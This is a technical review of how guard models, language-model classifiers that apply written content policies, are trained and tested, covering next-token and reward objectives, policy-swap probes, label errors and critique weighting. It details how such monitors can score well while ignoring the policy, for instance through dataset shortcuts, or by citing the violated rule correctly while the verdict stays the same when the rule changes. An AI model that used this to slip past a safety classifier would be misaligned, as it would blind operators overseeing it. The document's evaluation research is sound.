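# Training objectives for language-model classifiers that apply written content policies

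## What these classifiers do and the ways to train them

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether content violates a written content policy. Marketplaces, forums and game companies can use one to screen what people post. Companies that run chatbots use guard models to check users' requests and the chatbot's answers, and more recently, records of what AI agents have done with their tools.

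OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts guard models with the older kind of moderation classifier. To build the older kind, staff collect thousands of examples, label them under a policy, and train a classifier on the labels. The classifier is not given the policy itself, so it has to infer the rules from what the examples labeled "unsafe" have in common, and someone has to retrain it when the rules change. A guard model takes the policy as part of its input, so an operator can in principle change the rules by editing a document. Whether the verdicts then change as they should depends a good deal on how the developers trained the model.

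### The task

These classifiers take a policy and an item of content and return a verdict of safe or violating, sometimes with the rule the content breaks or the category of violation. Many guard models also write a critique, a short explanation of the verdict.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, give a definition for records of agent behaviour that works just as well for a single message. A policy *p* is an ordered list of rules, each with its own identifier. For content *c*, the correct verdict is the set of rules that the content breaks:

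$$S^*(p,c)=\{\, i : c \text{ violates rule } r_i \text{ of } p \,\}$$

If the set is empty, the content is safe. An identifier such as "R3" has no meaning outside the policy that contains it. Small differences in a rule's wording can change whether content violates it. Feng and colleagues give the example of a record in which an agent's tool call failed. The record violates a rule against attempting the operation but not one against completing it.

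The correct verdict depends on both the message and the policy. For example, the message "Selling my chef's knife, $40" is safe on an online marketplace that bans weapons but exempts kitchen tools, and violating on one that bans all blades. A model that bases its verdict on the message alone must give the same answer on both sites, so it will be right on one and wrong on the other.

Real policies are longer than this, and their rules interact. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can name every rule a conversation breaks, using 1,000 synthetic conversations and 3,000 policies with about twenty rules each. GPT-5.5, the best of the fifteen models tested, got the complete set right in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when the policies contained exceptions (the kitchen-tool clause is a small one) and conditional requirements, and 12.9% when the researchers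 rewrote the policies around invented concepts. The scoring is strict, since missing one rule counts as failure, but strictness alone can't easily explain the decline.

### Fixed and run-time policies

A fixed policy is the same in training and in use, while a run-time policy arrives with each request and may be one the model never saw in training. A guard model that takes rules in its prompt may still handle only a fixed policy. If every training prompt contained the same rules, the model may have learned them in its weights and make little use of the prompt's text.

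According to Zhang and colleagues, most well-known guard models are built for fixed policies, among them Meta's Llama Guard series, Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls such models "prebaked". Models such as DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard instead take whatever policy the operator writes.

Some recent models have default categories that can be changed or replaced at run time. The Alibaba model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has 28 built-in categories. Its prompt lists only their names because the model learned their criteria during training. An operator can add a category at run time, or widen or narrow an existing one, by describing the change in the prompt. *SingGuard* (2026) has a default list of risk categories in its prompt template, and a policy that comes with the request replaces the whole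 list.

A classifier trained on a fixed policy is a reasonable choice for a platform whose rules rarely change. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons directly from a policy. For the marketplace that exempts kitchen tools, a model that has only memorised that chef's knives are allowed works until the marketplace changes that rule.

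### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a guard model screens 100 listings, of which 20 are violations. It flags 25 listings, and 15 of those are real violations. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations: 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of violations that the model flags: 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.60\times 0.75}{0.60+0.75}\approx 0.67$$

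The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot have a high F1 through precision alone. A high accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is easier to reach. Accuracy here is 85%, but a model that flagged nothing would still reach 80%.

Feng and colleagues found a real case of this when they ran Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B on DynaBench, a test of 543 items, each with its own rules. Of these items, 267 are violations. The model had a precision of 100%, a recall of 2.25% and an F1 of 4.4%, which works out to six violations caught and 261 missed. It had the policy in its prompt but kept to its built-in harm categories. Zhang and colleagues point out that DynaBench contains many rules like "Never use emojis", which no harm taxonomy covers, so the result is weak evidence of how well Qwen3Guard does the job Alibaba built it for. But it shows how many violations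 a classifier can miss if it keeps to a fixed policy when different rules apply.

F1 ignores the safe items that a model correctly lets through, so an F1 score means little without the share of violations in the test. On a test where half the items are violations, a model that flags everything has 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7%. DynaGuard-4B had almost the same F1, 66.9%, on the balanced test set that Feng and colleagues built. But its accuracy was 67.3%, well above the 50% from flagging everything, so it could partly tell violations from safe items.

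### Two families of training objective

Developers train guard models in two main ways, and often use one after the other.

Next-token training, also known as supervised fine-tuning, works by imitation. For each training input *x* (a policy and an item of content) there is a reference answer *y\**, made of a label and often a critique. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to make the reference answer more probable:

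$$\max_\theta\ \log p_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\max_\theta\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\big(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t}\big)$$

In the knife example under the first policy, the reference answer might be "safe", followed by a sentence explaining that a chef's knife is a kitchen tool and the exemption applies. If the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.9, that token contributes −0.11 to the sum. At a probability of 0.1 it contributes −2.30, so training adjusts the model more strongly. In label-only training, the label is the whole reference answer, whereas a critique of fifty tokens adds fifty terms to the label's one. Feng and colleagues give the label tokens four times the weight of the others to reduce this imbalance.

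Throughout this process, the model assigns a probability to each token of someone else's answer, given the correct text before that token, and never has to produce an answer itself.

A verdict reward works on answers that the model generates itself. The model writes an answer *y*, a program extracts the verdict and compares it with the correct verdict *v\**, and the answer receives a score *R*: in the simplest scheme, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the score the model can expect:

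$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(y,v^*)\big]$$

Suppose the model answers the knife question eight times under the first policy, and five answers end in "safe" while three end in "violating". Training makes answers like the five more likely and answers like the three less likely. GRPO, the usual algorithm in this literature, scores each answer against the average of its group. Nobody has to write a reference critique, and the model can word its explanation in any way that leads to the right verdict. However, the reward does not check the explanation. Feng and colleagues use a more detailed reward that gives partial credit for finding some of the broken rules, but they note that it does not independently verify whether the accompanying analysis is factually correct.

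Maximising the expected score and next-token training are closely related when the answer is only a label, because the expected score is the probability of the correct label and next-token training maximises the logarithm of that probability. The two objectives differ more when the answer contains other text. The difference matters most for a reasoning trace, which the model writes before its verdict so that the verdict can depend on it.

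Training with a reward usually comes after imitation, which is training on demonstrations. *RePolicy* (2026) trains a guard model for agents to pick the applicable policy from a library and then apply it. It first uses demonstrations to teach the answer format and the order of the steps, then uses feedback on the model's own attempts to improve its decisions. Many of the available experiments therefore compare imitation with imitation plus a reward, and few test a reward alone.

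People who train or evaluate guard models need to know whether imitating reference answers is enough to produce accurate verdicts that depend on the policy text, or whether training must reward correctness directly. In support of direct reward, OpenAI says it trained the internal predecessor of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding agreement with human experts, and that this taught the model to reason about how the policy leads to its judgment.

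Under either objective, though, a model can be accurate without depending on the policy. If every training example carries the policy with the kitchen-tool exemption, the correct label depends on the listing alone, and a model can match every reference label, or collect every reward, without using the policy text. Neither formula penalises this. To train the model to use the policy, the data must include examples in which the policy changes and the correct verdict changes with it. An experiment that switches to a reward and varies the policies at the same time cannot show which change caused any improvement.

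### History: Llama Guard and its successors

This line of work began in December 2023 with *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), for which a team at Meta fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to moderate conversations between people and chatbots. The prompt contained a taxonomy of six harm categories, with descriptions of what each did and did not cover, followed by the conversation and an instruction about the output format. The team trained the model to answer with the single token "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, a second line with the category codes. An operator could use the probability of the first token as a score. The dataset held only 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and the team reserved a quarter of them for evaluation.

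Inan and colleagues wanted the model to respond to the categories it was given, so in some training examples they deleted every category that the content violated and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. Neither step changed the categories' definitions.

Inan and colleagues give thin evidence for their claim that prompting is an effective way to adapt Llama Guard to a new policy. They tested it on OpenAI's moderation dataset and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.837 without adaptation, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and 0.872 with a few examples per category as well. But OpenAI's categories overlap heavily with Llama Guard's own, so a model could have scored nearly as well without using the new categories. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark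 paper that compares the features of guard models, lists all four generations of Llama Guard as lacking support for custom categories.

Llama Guard's immediate successors mostly changed the taxonomy and the data. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Llama Guard 3 has 14 hazard categories and ShieldGemma has four. *Opir* (2026) describes a series of NVIDIA models that began with a version of Llama Guard fine-tuned on 13 risk categories and by 2025 included a model with an optional reasoning trace for custom policies. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025.

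Run-time policies became a common design goal in 2026, but developers disagree about how much text a guard model should generate. RePolicy and Feng and colleagues' AdaGuard generate a rationale or analysis along with the verdict. An unrelated model with the same name, described in *AdaGuard* (2026), has three reasoning modes, including one in which the model itself determines whether to reason about a given policy. *Shieldstral* (2026) instead turns the policy into a yes-or-no question and computes a score from the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no". Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* gives "Does this content promote physical violence?" as a typical query. The newest model, Musubi's PolicyLM, reads a policy and returns scores for several categories in one pass, without generating text. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) announced it on October 6 in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM,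 and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*.

General benchmarks do not yet show which of these approaches is better. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports an average F1 of 84.9% on text for both Shieldstral and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, compared with 69.1% for Llama Guard 4. Mistral trained Shieldstral on examples with one-token answers, while gpt-oss-safeguard reasons at length before answering. The two also differ in size and training data, and a model can do well on standard tests of harmful content without following an unusual policy.

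## How to test whether a verdict follows the written policy

Ordinary benchmarks pair each item of content with one policy and one correct label, so a high F1 often doesn't show whether a guard model applies the policy or is accurate without it. To find out, a tester has to change the policy and keep the content the same.

### What an overall score hides

Suppose a guard model ignores the policy and is right on 900 of 1,000 items. The operator then adopts a new policy that reverses the correct verdict on 100 of the 1,000 items, but the model's verdicts don't change. If its errors are spread evenly across the items, it is now wrong on 90 of the reversed items and right by accident on the other 10. It is still right on 810 of the remaining 900 items, for a total of 820 correct verdicts, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 82%.

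More generally, if such a model has accuracy *a* and the new policy reverses a share *r* of the labels, its new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-r)+(1-a)\,r$$

The model is right on 10% of the reversed items, but an operator who looked only at the 82% might think it had adapted fairly well.

A policy-swap test uses only items like these. It keeps the content the same, changes the policy so that the correct verdict changes, and checks whether the model's verdict changes too. Each item appears twice, once with "safe" as the correct verdict and once with "violating". As in the chef's knife example, a model that ignores the policy gets exactly one verdict in each pair right. It scores 50% if the tester counts single verdicts and 0% if only pairs with both verdicts right count. Coin flips would get both right 25% of the time. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to images.

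A model can score well on some existing benchmarks without applying the policy. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a simple word-counting classifier on seven public compliance benchmarks and concluded that four of them could not show whether a detector uses the rules at all. On DynaBench, word counts from the conversation alone gave an AUROC of 0.982. (AUROC is the chance that a random violation gets a higher score than a random safe item, so 0.5 is guessing.) On SafePyramid, the text of the rule alone gave at least 0.90, and the conversation alone gave exactly 0.5.

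The classifier that produced the DynaBench figure had learned from other parts of the test set. When Sadhu and colleagues trained it on DynaBench's training data instead, its F1 on the test set was only 0.51 to 0.61, so a real guard model may never have learned this shortcut. Still, a high score on a test with such a shortcut is poor evidence that a model used the policy.

### Removing the whole policy

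The simplest test is to delete only the policy from the prompt. If the verdicts hardly change, the model has either memorised a fixed policy or is judging harm in general.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran this test in *LPG* before presenting their own guard model, Latent Policy Guardrail. They tested DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built for run-time policies, and Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, with and without the thinking mode in which it writes out its reasoning first. Removing the policy lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 points. The models then answered "safe" almost every time, so F1 fell below 6% in all three cases, from 26.9% for Qwen3-4B without thinking, 55.1% for Qwen3-4B with thinking and 56.6% for DynaGuard-8B.

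A drop in flagged messages when the rules are removed from the prompt is only weak evidence that a model follows the policy. No message can break an empty list of rules, so a model can learn to answer "safe" whenever the list is empty without using the rules when they are present. A model that flags every hostile message whenever the prompt contains some rules, regardless of their content, would show the same drop.

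Deleting the policy also shortens the prompt, which can itself affect the result. Sadhu and colleagues ran Li and colleagues' model, LPG-4B, on DynaBench and got an AUROC of 0.913 with no policy and 0.681 with the correct one. They think the policy pushed useful parts of the conversation out of the model's 1,024-token window. A better control is to replace the policy with one from another case. LPG-4B scored 0.687 with an unrelated policy, so the correct policy helped no more than a wrong one.

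### Removing only the violated rule

A more specific test is to delete the rule that the content breaks and keep the others. The remaining text still looks like a policy, but the correct verdict is now "safe".

Li and colleagues did this on items labelled as violations. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and its thinking mode did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, the only one of the three trained for this task, did so in 36%. Li and colleagues conclude that its training had weakened an ability that general-purpose models keep.

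Li and colleagues do not name the dataset for this probe, but they very likely used a modified version of DynaBench's 543-item test set, because the F1 scores they report for the probe match their scores on that version. DynaBench policies have 13.8 rules on average. To make the modified version, Li and colleagues shuffled the rules for half of the items. For 30% of the violating items, they also deleted the violated rules and changed the labels to "safe".

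There are several possible reasons for a low figure besides ignoring the policy:

- The content may break another rule that the annotators did not mark. With about thirteen rules left in the list this is a real possibility, and "violating" would then still be correct.
- A model may simply flag a lot, in which case deleting one rule does not bring it below its threshold for "violating".
- The models differ in size and origin. The probe did not include DynaGuard-8B's own base model before fine-tuning, so it can't show that the fine-tuning caused the problem.

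The second explanation can be checked against the published scores, because accuracy and F1 together determine how many violations a model caught. On 543 items, Qwen3-4B caught about 37, its thinking mode about 117 and DynaGuard-8B about 100. Qwen3-4B therefore answers "safe" most of the time, and almost any disturbance could turn one of its few "violating" verdicts into "safe". If only verdicts that began as "violating" count as changes, its 64% also rests on very few items and has a margin of error of around 15 points either way. The same arithmetic implies that the thinking mode flagged about 70 more items than DynaGuard-8B, yet it changed its verdict far more often when the rule was removed, so a general readiness to flag does not explain that gap.

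Unmarked violations are harder to rule out, but they would affect all three models, and the thinking mode's 82% suggests that they cannot explain most of DynaGuard-8B's failures. Most likely, DynaGuard-8B relies heavily on the content, and 36% somewhat understates how much it uses the rules.

Li and colleagues did not report this probe for their own model, but Sadhu and colleagues ran a version of it on LPG-4B, using new cases with one relevant rule and four irrelevant ones. LPG-4B flagged 182 of 200 violations. When they removed the violated rule, LPG-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 44.5% of those 182 cases. The 36% and 64% came from different cases, so this rate can't be ranked against them, but LPG-4B clearly has some of the same weakness.

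### Reversing the verdict with an exception

Removing a rule always changes the correct verdict from "violating" to "safe", so it favours models that lean towards "safe". It also takes the relevant words out of the prompt, which adding an exception avoids. If "No blades" becomes "No blades, except kitchen tools", the policy still bans blades, and the model has to work out that a chef's knife falls under the exception. Adding exceptions is also more realistic, since operators amend rules more often than they delete them.

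Such pairs can also contain a shortcut. If the policy version with an exception always makes the item safe, a model can learn to answer "safe" whenever a policy has an exception, without comparing the policy with the item. Sadhu and colleagues found a similar problem in one of their early tests, which paired each scenario with one permissive and one prohibitive rule. Simple cues in the rules' wording gave an AUROC of 0.71.

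The remedy is to cross two policies with two items:

| Listing | "No blades, except kitchen tools" | "No blades, except hunting tools" |
|---|---|---|
| Chef's knife | safe | violating |
| Hunting knife | violating | safe |

Each of the two policies appears once with each verdict, and so does each of the two listings, so neither the policy nor the listing predicts the verdict by itself. A model that ignores either one gets two of the four combinations right, and random guessing gets all four right one time in sixteen.

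Sadhu and colleagues built 200 sets of this kind from regulatory rules. In one set, the first rule allows a bank to use simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The second rule swaps the limits. The two scenarios describe a retail account and an institutional account, each holding $2,500. To get all four verdicts right, a model has to identify the type of account, find the limit for that type and compare it with the balance.

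LPG-4B got all four right in 1.0% of the sets, with an AUROC of 0.535. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, got no sets right when it had to answer with a single token, but got about 74% right when Sadhu and colleagues let it reason step by step first. This shows that the task is solvable, although they tested step-by-step reasoning on only 40 sets with one prompt, so the true figure could be anywhere from 59% to 85%.

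Another test replaced the violated rule with its permissive counterpart in cases that LPG-4B had flagged as violations. The verdict changed in 7.1% of cases. In related tests where the violated rule stayed in the list, LPG-4B cited that rule's position correctly 91% to 95% of the time. An operator who audited the model by checking those citations would not have learned that its verdict usually stays the same when the rule changes.

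A model could also fail on these sets because it does arithmetic poorly or mixes up the two account types. The test therefore shows that the model does not apply the rule, but not which step goes wrong. No arithmetic is needed when the rule is removed altogether, yet LPG-4B still kept more than half of its "violating" verdicts.

Changes in a policy's general strictness are easier for models to follow. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested general-purpose models that judge records of agent behaviour. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, but used wording such as "clear and significant violations" instead of "any violation", changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the model. All but one of the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". These models clearly respond to the policy, but a model that picked up only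 on how severe the policy sounds would produce the same pattern, and the number of changes does not show whether the right verdicts changed.

### Shuffling, renaming and rewording

Reordering the rules, giving them new identifiers or rephrasing them without changing their meaning should not change the verdict. These edits test whether a model depends on features of the policy that should not matter. If R3 becomes R7, a model that has memorised what "R3" meant in training will cite the wrong rule.

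*AdaGuard* has the model list the broken rules in the order the policy gives them, so shuffling the rules changes the correct output text but not the set of broken rules. When scoring, testers should translate any renamed identifiers back to the originals, then compare the sets.

Li and colleagues ran their shuffling test on 2,000 items from GuardSet-X, a collection of synthetic violations and safe counterparts. The last column below gives the share of items whose verdict stayed the same across orderings.

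| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B had the second most stable verdicts but lost the most accuracy, 7.4 points, because its verdicts changed fairly rarely but mostly for the worse. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard model that writes out its reasoning, gained 6.4 points of accuracy while about a third of its verdicts changed. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this instability.

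Li and colleagues also cite high standard deviations, between 31 and 47 points, as a sign that verdicts flip arbitrarily. These add no information beyond the averages, because when each item counts as either stable or unstable, the average determines the standard deviation. An average of 86.7%, for example, always gives about 34 points.

Models can also give different verdicts when nothing at all has changed. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each identical prompt three times and subtracted the rate of disagreement between runs from the rate at which rewrites changed verdicts:

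$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{rerun}}$$

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each type of rewrite that kept the meaning, but it also changed 6.8% when rerun without any rewrite. For the three types of rewrite together, the excess over the rerun rate was 1.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

For the other three small models, moving a policy's exceptions from the rules they modify to a separate section at the front changed more verdicts than rerunning did. The excess was 6.4% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no excess. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and threshold. These models are general-purpose judges, so the figures may not apply to guard models, but they are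 a reason to test any edit that moves exceptions.

A model that ignores the policy passes all of these tests perfectly. LPG-4B kept the same verdict in 92.5% of cases when Sadhu and colleagues reordered its rules, but its output also barely changed when they reversed the meaning of the violated rule. Stability is therefore meaningful only in a model that has also passed a policy-swap test.

### Using an unseen policy

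The last test gives the model a policy that was not in its training data. This detects memorisation, and it is the most important test for an operator who plans to write new rules. But a new policy may require much the same verdicts as the old ones, so a model that flags whatever seems harmful will do well on unseen policies against harmful content.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the dataset GuardSet-X, also known as Poly-Guard, from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media. They used GPT-4o to help extract over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories. They then had language models with few safety restrictions write content that breaks a given rule, and produced a safe counterpart by keeping the topic and reversing the intent. The dataset has over 100,000 items.

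The rules come from real organisations, which is a strength. But the violating item in each pair has a harmful intent and its counterpart a harmless one, so a model could often separate them by intent without using the rule. The safe counterparts are useful for testing whether a model overreacts to sensitive topics, but they are not policy swaps, because each pair changes the content under the same rule.

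Whether a benchmark counts as unseen also depends on the model's training data. LPG-4B reached 96.9% accuracy on GuardSet-X, 15 points above DynaGuard-8B, after training on 7,491 GuardSet-X records separate from the test items. Both models had used DynaBench's original training data, and Li and colleagues report 72.2% for LPG-4B and 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B on the modified DynaBench.

A stricter test holds out an entire domain from training. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) ran this test on PolicyGuardBench, which has 59,997 examples, each pairing a policy with a record of an AI agent using a website. The websites fall into five domains, including shopping, maps and software development. Classifiers trained on four domains averaged 90.8% accuracy on the fifth, compared with 93.3% on the domains used in training.

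The paper takes the small gap as evidence that its model learned about compliance in general and not the quirks of the data. This is only partly convincing, because GPT-4o drafted the policies in all five domains and one model did most of the labelling, so any habits of those two models would also appear in the held-out domain.

SafePyramid's invented concepts are harder to get right by general judgment, and models scored far lower on them. Zhang and colleagues also found that models did better when checking one rule at a time. Testing one rule at a time is a useful follow-up when a guard model fails on a new policy, because it helps separate difficulty with a long document from difficulty with the rules themselves.

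### Who decides the correct verdict

All of these tests require someone to know the right answer under the changed policy. The operator of a real marketplace can settle a disputed case, but an invented policy has no operator, so the answer comes from the person or model that wrote the label.

For PolicyGuardBench, Wen and colleagues started with 733 agent records and had GPT-4o propose two or three policies for each, which they filtered down to 2,195. They labelled a sample by hand to establish guidelines. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B then labelled the rest by following the hand-labelled examples, and people reviewed the cases where its labels were uncertain or inconsistent. As a check, annotators relabelled 287 pairs from scratch and agreed with the benchmark on 89.8% of them. Given the sample size, agreement across the whole benchmark is probably between 86% and 93%.

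Wen and colleagues trace most of the disagreements to ambiguous policies and to records that require domain knowledge. Some of their own model's errors look similar. For example, it confused clicking on a text box with entering text, and a rule's author might have to decide whether a click counts as entry.

Possible label errors limit what an accuracy score on this benchmark can show. PolicyGuard-4B scored 90.1%, so it disagreed with the benchmark's labels on 9.9% of items. If the new annotations are right, about 10.2% of the benchmark's labels are wrong. There are only two possible verdicts, so the model is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong label. Its true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from about 79.9%, if it disagreed only with correct labels, to about 99.7%, if it disagreed only with wrong ones. A model that always agreed with the new annotations would score only 89.8%, slightly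 below PolicyGuard-4B. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89.8% and Llama-3.3-70B 90.5%, and differences that small are weak evidence of which model applies policies best. PolicyGuard-4B also has an advantage because it trained on labels from the same process and may have learned that process's mistakes.

Label errors lower scores more on paired tests than on single-item tests. If each label is right 89.8% of the time and the errors are independent, both labels in a pair are right only 81% of the time, so a perfect model would score 81%. With sets of four, it would score 65%. Annotators may also agree less on the items that a policy-swap test needs. PolicyGuardBench includes randomly matched policies that a record does not violate, and many of these should be easy to label. Annotators are more likely to disagree when the verdict depends on a single exception.

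Sadhu and colleagues avoided the problem by computing their labels from numerical limits, but this meant they could test only rules that a program can check. For rules that require judgment, the best option is to have several people label both halves of each pair and to keep only the pairs on which they agree. Dropping the other pairs makes the test easier than real moderation, but it rules out bad labels as the reason a model fails.

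## Next-token training on labels and critiques

Once a developer has reliable labels, they decide what the model should learn to write. The reference answer can be the label alone, the label followed by a critique, or a reasoning trace followed by the label. In most published comparisons, the label followed by a critique scores highest, usually by a few points, though it is less clear that reasoning produces the gain.

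### Label-only training is classification

When the reference answer is a single token, next-token training is the same as training an ordinary classifier. Suppose the correct answer for the knife listing is "safe". The model reads the policy and the listing, computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

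The next-token objective adds up one term per answer token. Here there is only one token, so the loss is $-\log p_{\text{safe}}$, which is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier with one class for every token in the vocabulary. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the derivative of this loss with respect to each score, where $y^*$ is the correct token:

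$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v}=p_v-\mathbb{1}[v=y^*]$$

When the correct label is "safe", training raises the score of "safe" in proportion to $1-p_{\text{safe}}$ and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability.

A moderation classifier needs only two classes, while a language model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. The surplus classes make little difference, because the loss splits into two parts:

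$$-\log p_{\text{safe}}=-\log\,(p_{\text{safe}}+p_{\text{unsafe}})\;-\;\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}}{p_{\text{safe}}+p_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

The term with the sum penalises the model for answering with anything other than the two labels. The term with the fraction is the loss of a two-class classifier, which depends only on the difference between the two labels' scores. If the correct label is "safe" and the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.72, "unsafe" 0.18 and all other tokens 0.10, the loss is 0.33, of which 0.11 comes from the probability given to other tokens and 0.22 from the choice between the labels. A little training teaches the model to use only the two labels, and the rest of the training is logistic regression on the model's internal representation of the policy and the content. A separate two-way output layer would minimise almost the same loss, although its calibration and the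 compute it needs can differ.

Labels with several tokens work the same way. When Llama Guard outputs "unsafe" and then a category code, predicting each token is a separate classification problem, conditioned on the tokens before it.

### How a critique dilutes the verdict

Suppose the reference answer has three verdict tokens and a critique of 150 tokens. Standard next-token training weights all tokens equally, so the verdict carries 3/153 of the total weight, or about 2%. If the developer gives each verdict token a weight of 4, as Feng and colleagues do in AdaGuard, the verdict's share rises to 12/162, or about 7%. Each verdict token would need a weight of 50 for the verdict to count as much as the critique.

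*Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter detector that writes one label token and then about 150 tokens of analysis. Its validation loss fell quickly during standard training, but its accuracy was close to chance on contrasting pairs of cases built to catch shortcuts. The model had learned to give the majority label and follow it with fluent, generic analysis. This failure was hard to see in the overall loss because the label was only one of about 151 terms. Anyone who trains on critiques should therefore track the loss on the label tokens separately.

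The researchers responded by giving the label token a large extra weight, and several developers of moderation models have done something similar. *SafeVision* (2025), which describes a guard model for images, weights verdict tokens more heavily than explanations. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) divides a structured answer into logical components and weights each by its importance. In *ToxiFrench* (2025), a detector of toxic French text reasons before it gives a label, and the weight on the label increases during training. Its developers also tried dividing the answer more finely, but a simple split between reasoning and label worked best.

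Extra weight on the verdict token also amplifies the effect of wrong labels. A positive weight changes the size of a token's gradient but not its direction, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out. A verdict weight of 4 therefore quadruples the verdict token's gradient on mislabelled examples as well as on correct ones.

### Share of weight is not share of gradient

The verdict's influence on training can be much larger or smaller than its 2% weight in the formula because, by the derivative above, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$. The push is 0.01 for a token that the model already predicts with a probability of 0.99, and 0.9 for a token it predicts with a probability of 0.1.

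Most tokens in an explanation are easy to predict from the words before them. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) measured the loss on each token after training on long reasoning traces and found that a minority of high-loss tokens supplied most of the training signal.

Suppose that 140 of the 150 critique tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the other ten have a probability of 0.5. Their pushes add up to 6.4. Two of the three verdict tokens are formatting at 0.99, and the third decides between "safe" and "violating". If the model gives the correct decision a probability of 0.1, the verdict tokens contribute 0.92, or about 13% of the total. If it gives the correct decision 0.99, they contribute 0.03, or about 0.5%. The verdict's contribution therefore exceeds its 2% share of the tokens when the model is badly wrong and falls well below it when the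 model is already right. The financial paper's claim that the label supplies less than 0.7% of the gradient would be correct only if every token had the same push.

This calculation still ignores how the gradients from different tokens interact. They act on the same parameters, so they can reinforce or cancel each other. To predict the words "kitchen tool" in a critique of the knife listing, the model has to represent the knife as a kitchen tool, and it can use that representation for the verdict too. Training on words like these may therefore improve the verdict, while training on "this listing is considered" probably does not. Experiments are needed to determine whether critiques help on balance.

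### Label first or reasoning first

A model that gives its label first chooses a verdict $v$ from the input $x$, then writes a critique $c$ to go with it. A model that reasons first writes a trace $r$ and chooses the verdict afterwards:

$$p(v\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,v)\qquad\text{or}\qquad p(r\mid x)\,p(v\mid x,r)$$

In the label-first format, the critique cannot affect the verdict when the model is in use, so the operator can stop the model after the label and get the same decision. Critiques can improve the verdict only by changing the model's weights during training. For the same reason, nothing guarantees that a rationale written after the answer reflects how the model reached it, as *SCOTT* (2023) notes.

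In the reasoning-first format, the trace can help, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B on the bank-account cases that Sadhu and colleagues built. But if the model writes early in the trace that a chef's knife is a hunting tool, its verdict will probably follow from that mistake.

Imitation makes this problem worse. In the training data, the trace nearly always leads to the correct label. After a trace that ends with "so the exemption applies", the model can give "safe" a probability close to 1 without using the listing again, so the label token adds almost nothing to training. The model learns to output whatever label the trace implies. In use, the model writes the trace itself, and its training included few examples of recovering from a bad one.

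In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) tested whether a rationale helps more before or after the label, using three datasets of multiple-choice questions that test common sense. They fine-tuned GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B on rationales from Mistral-7B. Accuracy averaged 64.9% with labels alone, 69.9% with the rationale before the label and 73.2% with the rationale after it. The rationale worked better after the label for every model on every dataset.

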